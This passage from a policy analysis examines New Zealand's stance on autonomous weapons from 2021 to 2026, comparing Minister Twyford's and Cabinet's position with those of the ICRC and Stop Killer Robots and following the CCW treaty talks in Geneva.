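Military partnerships were another constraint. In his announcement, Twyford promised to maintain "interoperability with key defence partners", meaning the ability to fight and train alongside them. Three academics, Moses, Ford and Troath, pointed out in The Conversation that the United States and Australia were investing heavily in autonomy and building systems to coordinate their forces in battle. They explained that if New Zealand led a campaign to ban those systems, its forces might be shut out of joint exercises.

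Australia's projects include the Ghost Bat, an autonomous aircraft developed with Boeing, and the Ghost Shark, an autonomous submarine from the American company Anduril, according to SafeGround's *Australia and autonomous weapons* (2025). An aircraft or submarine that navigates by itself does not necessarily choose its own targets, so a ban might not affect either. Interoperability does not require a weak ban. The 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, to which New Zealand belongs, lets members conduct joint operations with countries that have not joined. But a small force that depends on its partners' equipment has reason to worry that the treaty cannot make those countries share their technology.

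Moses, Ford and Troath noted that New Zealand companies and universities work on computer vision, robotics and swarms, all of which have military uses, and that some engineers wanted limits while others were attracted by military contracts. Officials consulted the industry before the decision. Tech New Zealand's *Forming New Zealand's policy approach to autonomous weapons systems* (2021) invited people to share their views with Twyford and MFAT at an event on 21 June. In November Twyford promised that the sector could still pursue "the peaceful development of AI". That promise barely weakens a weapons treaty, since a treaty can restrict weapons without restricting image recognition. It is harder to apply to companies that sell the same software to farmers and to foreign armies, and he did not say what would happen to them.

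Moses, Ford and Troath had these pressures in mind when they wrote that Twyford's statements wavered "between bullish and reserved". They doubted that public opinion would shift what they called the government's "conservative and watchful position", and thought it premature to hope for another "anti-nuclear moment". They recommended surveying the relevant research in New Zealand and the weapons its partners were likely to deploy.

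Twyford had admitted to a compromise over this tension in his Otago lecture that May. Currie reported that, when challenged there about New Zealand's own forces, Twyford replied that nobody in government was questioning "those military fundamentals". He defended the compromise by arguing that a position the whole government shared would give him a platform for seeking a treaty. He told the Austrian conference that he was consulting the military and the technology sector for that reason.

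The critics underestimated how soon the government would move. Cabinet backed a binding treaty about three months after their article appeared. But they had identified the right obstacles, whose effect shows in Cabinet's concern for military benefits. The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted a stronger policy, but in *NZ Killer Robots Policy Welcome At Critical Juncture* it praised the work of winning agreement across government and industry. "Wavering" is a fair word for opposing every such weapon in principle while accepting some in practice. Twyford's only public explanation for moving from the first position to the second was that he had to.

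### The policy after Twyford

The National-led government reconfirmed the policy in January 2024. A briefing to ministers that month stressed the need to preserve access to technology for national security and for work with partners, according to RNZ's *New Zealand continues to call for ban on war robots* (2024). The briefing also called for human oversight and for holding people to account when weapons break the law.

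In May 2024 MFAT restated the rule in its submission to the UN Secretary-General. It said New Zealand does not call the weapons "lethal", although the Geneva group does, because humanitarian law does not formally use the term and New Zealand is concerned with the use of force, whether or not a system is lethal. The 2021 minute had already left the word out. The choice matters because a drone that blinds someone or destroys a water plant raises the same problems of prediction and control even if nobody dies. It also moves the policy somewhat away from Twyford's moral argument, which was about killing.

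MFAT rejected a blanket ban, saying it would be neither constructive nor likely to win broad support "at this time". Its wording on ethics also differed from Cabinet's. Cabinet had wanted to ban weapons that could not meet legal *or* ethical requirements, while MFAT described a ban on those that cannot comply with humanitarian law *and* fail to meet ethical requirements. Taken literally, MFAT's version would not cover a lawful weapon, however unethical it was. This may be loose drafting, because the same submission asked for both law and ethics to be given weight.

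But New Zealand's statements in Geneva that year support the same conclusion. In MFAT's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the diplomat Nicholas Clutterbuck sought a ban on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, including those "with effects that cannot be anticipated or controlled", and added that ethical concerns should be "duly reflected". When MFAT official Jikita de Schot repeated the proposed ban at a later session, she mentioned ethics only as one of several issues in other countries' submissions, so New Zealand's position had kept more of Twyford's legal argument than of his moral one.

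In MFAT's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2025), another submission to the UN, New Zealand called meaningful human control "essential", but only over nuclear weapons. On autonomous weapons, MFAT had listed "meaningful" and "sufficient" control among several competing terms in 2024 and said countries were some way from agreement.

The draft under discussion in Geneva in March 2026 used another formula, "context appropriate human judgment and control" (Al-Monitor 2026). UNA-UK had complained that a similar phrase in British policy, "context appropriate human involvement", could mean almost anything. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, reported that some participants at a meeting before the March session pointed out that the draft lacked earlier agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. New Zealand had a more specific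 reason for concern than UNA-UK, because predictability was the core of Cabinet's test.

In November 2026 New Zealand joined Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Panama in proposing treaty negotiations at a CCW review conference. The proposal failed, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Løvold (2026) wrote in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia had reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Neither remained in the final text. New Zealand had been seeking two tiers of rules, prohibitions and restrictions, since 2021.

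## How his position compares with the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots

Like Twyford, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Stop Killer Robots want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Their main difference from him is that both would ban any autonomous weapon that targets people, however predictable it is. New Zealand's policy of November 2021 did not include such a ban.

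### The Red Cross position

The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation in Geneva whose mandate includes promoting the law of war. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS told Defense One (2021) that many states were likely to "take their cues" from it on autonomous weapons.

The ICRC published its position on 12 May 2021, six months before New Zealand's Cabinet settled its own. It asked states to ban autonomous weapons that apply force against people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also asked them to limit all other autonomous weapons. States could restrict targets to things that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, and allow the weapons only in places without civilians. They could also limit how long, how widely and on what scale a weapon operates, and require a person to supervise it and be able to step in or switch it off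 in time.

The first ban is close to Cabinet's, but it covers weapons "designed or used" in an unpredictable way. That wording would include a well-tested drone that an army releases over a crowded town, which Cabinet's ban on unpredictable systems might not cover.

The ICRC gave an ethical reason for the ban on targeting people, safeguarding humanity, and a legal one, protecting civilians and fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. It developed the legal reason in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which revised an October 2025 paper and repeated both bans. The ICRC argued that an officer who has to judge an attack before activating the weapon must judge every strike it could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. The officer can do that for a warship, which stays a military target from one hour to the next,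 but a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer guarding his sheep, or a fighter about to surrender.

This argument shows that lawful attacks on people would be very difficult for such a weapon, but it doesn't show that they would be impossible. History supports the ICRC's position, though. By the ICRC's definition, a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, and states tried restricting mines and requiring precautions before they gave up and banned the anti-personnel kind. The ICRC's proposed limits are also fairly modest, because armed forces already use most autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians, and with an operator watching. The limits would probably allow New Zealand's Phalanx guns.

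### Stop Killer Robots and digital dehumanisation

Stop Killer Robots (2025), which then had more than 270 member organisations, told a UN meeting in New York that a treaty should ensure meaningful human control over all weapons and ban those that people cannot properly control or that target people. The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots adds that states should have positive obligations to maintain control over every system they keep.

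The ICRC's legal argument is that human judgement matters because attackers cannot obey the law without it. Stop Killer Robots treats control as worth having for its own sake. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the campaign complained that the Geneva talks had concentrated so much on compliance with international law that they risked downplaying control. The ICRC has since moved towards the campaign's vocabulary. Its 2021 recommendations referred to "human control and judgement", but in the headline of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, it urged states to preserve "meaningful human control".

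Stop Killer Robots rests its moral case on what it calls digital dehumanisation, which it defines as reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions, or take actions, that harm them. For example, a weapon's sensors might register a man's heat, gait and the outline of his rifle, and its software would fire when these matched a profile. The campaign holds that this would wrong him even if he were an enemy fighter, because nothing involved in selecting him could recognise him as a human being.

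As worded, the definition would also cover the AI targeting system used in Gaza and a bank's use of software to reject a loan application. Killing is worse than rejecting a loan, partly because the borrower can complain to someone. Anyone who accepts the idea would therefore have to condemn more than a treaty on autonomous weapons would forbid.

A harder objection is that soldiers already kill by profile. The law generally lets a sniper shoot a man for wearing the enemy's uniform, without knowing anything else about him. Unlike software, a sniper can choose not to shoot, but that makes little difference to the man if the sniper was always going to shoot. The ability to refuse matters more when a whole army automates its killing, because some of its soldiers would have refused.

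The campaign also warns that biased data would make these weapons more dangerous to groups that already face discrimination. Better data could weaken this argument because it is about errors, but the dehumanisation argument would still apply even if the data were perfect.

### Where the three agree and differ

| | Twyford and Cabinet (2021) | ICRC | Stop Killer Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral ground | Twyford: leaving the decision to kill to a machine is abhorrent. Cabinet: legal and ethical risk | Machine processes replace human decisions about life and death | Reducing people to data in order to kill them is wrong in itself |
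| What they would ban | Systems too unpredictable or uncontrollable to meet legal or ethical requirements | Unpredictable systems and systems that target people | Systems that people cannot meaningfully control and systems that target people |
| Weapons that target people | No specific ban | Ban | Ban |
| What control requires | Sufficient human control or oversight from design to use | Limits on target, duration, area, scale and situation, plus supervision and a way to intervene | Meaningful human control over all weapons, backed by positive duties |
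| Non-binding interim steps | Acceptable | Useful alongside new law | New Zealand branch fears they will cause delay |
| National law | International action first | Not among its 2021 recommendations | New Zealand branch wants it now |

Twyford, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Stop Killer Robots all want binding international rules, and all would let armies keep some autonomous weapons. This is true of Stop Killer Robots despite its name, because the positive duties it calls for make sense only for weapons that remain legal. On interim steps, the ICRC is closer to Twyford than to the New Zealand campaign, since it wrote that shared policy standards and good-practice guidance could complement new law.

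### Does his moral premise require a ban on targeting people?

A weapon could seem to pass Cabinet's test of predictability and still let software pick out a human being and kill him, which Twyford called abhorrent. For example, an army could fence off a strip of border, clear it of civilians, put up warning signs and install guns that shoot anyone who enters between dusk and dawn. The guns would be confined in space and time, and the commander would know almost exactly what they would do.

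Existing law would deal with part of this case. If a soldier walks into the strip with his hands up, the guns will predictably and unlawfully shoot him. If the designers instead design the guns to recognise surrender and injury, the legal objection becomes much weaker, but Twyford's moral objection is as strong as before.

Twyford could argue that no machine that selects people to kill is controllable enough to meet the ethical requirements mentioned in Cabinet's test. The wording allows this reading, but it would turn the test into a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people, and Cabinet could easily have said so if it had meant that.

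Or Twyford could argue that the commander made the decision when he switched the guns on. This is plausible for the border strip, but the United States and Israel use the same argument to deny that autonomy delegates decisions over life and death. If Twyford accepts it for predictable weapons, his moral objection applies only to unpredictable ones. So either his premise commits him to a ban on weapons that target people, or he meant something much narrower than he said. His remark that even a "pause button" does not make it acceptable for a machine to kill suggests that he meant the premise broadly.

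Taken broadly, however, Twyford's premise supports a wider ban than either of his allies proposes. A drone that autonomously destroys a tank also kills the crew, whose lives count as much as anyone's. The ICRC can explain why its proposed ban excludes weapons that target tanks, because a tank's legal status is much more stable than a person's. Stop Killer Robots can explain the exclusion too, because the drone's software looks for a vehicle and does not turn the crew into data. Twyford's premise provides no reason for the exclusion, so he would have needed one from another argument.

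The landmine treaty, which Twyford admired, bans mines that a person sets off but not most anti-vehicle mines. He could have sought a similar ban on autonomous weapons that target people without threatening the Phalanx, a naval gun that shoots down missiles.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still miss some of the worst cases. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was apparently looking for something like a propane tank, not a person. The ICRC's limits on other weapons would have covered it for three reasons: a petrol station is not military by nature, civilians were there, and nobody could supervise the drone after launch.

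### The New Zealand campaign's objections

Edwina Hughes, who coordinated the New Zealand campaign, identified three gaps in Cabinet's policy. Twyford replied to each in comments to Newsroom in November 2021.

Hughes called a ban on weapons that target humans "absolutely essential", according to the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Twyford answered that the policy was a starting point for negotiation. That is a fair answer if the government means to ask for more later, because a modest opening position can attract more states. But at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, New Zealand asked for negotiations on prohibitions and regulation and did not mention weapons that target humans, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

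Her second objection was to the government's support for non-binding guidelines, declarations or norms in the meantime, which she expected aggressive states to use to delay a treaty. Twyford called them a pragmatic step. Hughes's concern has since gained some support, because in October 2026 the United States and Russia wanted voluntary guidelines instead of a treaty, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. But both would presumably have opposed a treaty anyway, and guidelines may restrain some armies while the talks drag on. New Zealand has kept asking for binding law, so Twyford's concession does not seem to have hurt the campaign much.

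The campaign also wanted a ban in New Zealand law, since a treaty would take years. Twyford said international action should come first. This was his weakest reply, because New Zealand outlawed nuclear weapons on its own territory in 1987, thirty years before states adopted the UN treaty prohibiting them. The 1987 law also created the ministerial post he held. A domestic ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not have covered the only autonomous system the Defence Force reports using. It might have complicated future purchases or exercises with partners, which probably explains much of the government's reluctance, but Twyford did not give that reason.

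### The Geneva text and the talks of 2026

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, the draft that states took into 2026, resembled Cabinet's policy more than the position of the ICRC or Stop Killer Robots. It prohibited using a weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires, and it called for "context-appropriate" human control over other weapons. It did not explicitly ban targeting people. Its recommended measures drew partly on the ICRC's approach, with limits on duration, area, types of target and number of attacks. Under one measure, states "should" restrict the weapons to "military objects". Read literally, this excludes people as targets, but it was only a recommendation and its stated purpose was to protect civilians.

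Campaigners disliked the omission but accepted it for the time being. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* called a ban on anti-personnel systems critical but unlikely in the near term. On 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty told the experts that the prohibitions should extend to systems that target people, but that this could wait for negotiations. Twyford had told Hughes something very similar five years earlier, but unlike him, the campaigners said openly what they would ask for next.

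The text then got weaker. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, after what Austria described as last-minute changes from a few delegations. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC regretted that a ban on unpredictable weapons was dropped despite broad support throughout the talks. Brazil and Norway complained that the report also lacked the wording on predictability that critics had already found missing from the March draft. Scharre had predicted in 2021 that the debate would turn to what "unpredictable" means, but states reached agreement by leaving the ban out.

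The final report kept an agreed description of the weapons, a requirement for "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law, and the principle that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Türkiye said, in another United Nations transcript, that the references to control set no new legal standard. On that reading, the report is closer to the view of Twyford's predecessor, Winston Peters, that existing law already sets the limits, than to the positions of Twyford, the Red Cross or Stop Killer Robots. France and Spain thought the report preserved the two-tier approach, while Cuba thought it did not. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the text incomplete but sufficient for starting negotiations.

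On 29 October, in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, 163 states voted for a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations, as Løvold reported. Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The CCW, which meets in Geneva, decides by consensus, so the opposition of a few states outweighed the majority. Halfway through the November review conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but they secured only a promise to "elaborate" an accord.

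The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the process should work out which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which ones states can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The mandate does leave room for two tiers, one for banned weapons and one for regulated weapons, but Thöni described the banned tier only in terms of the law, while Twyford's main reason for wanting a ban was moral.

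The outcome also means that states will miss the 2026 deadline for a binding treaty. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC, two of the most prominent supporters of a treaty, jointly called for that deadline in October 2023. ThePrint reported that the chair of the expert talks had already conceded in March that they would realistically miss it.

Supporters have one other route inside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots pointed out in August that, under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of its 128 parties can call a negotiating conference. That takes 65 states, and 66 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text. Some of them may be reluctant to use the procedure against the wishes of the major military powers. South Africa and Germany, among others, want the work to stay in the CCW, and Singapore warned in September that a treaty without the states that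 build these weapons would hardly be effective.
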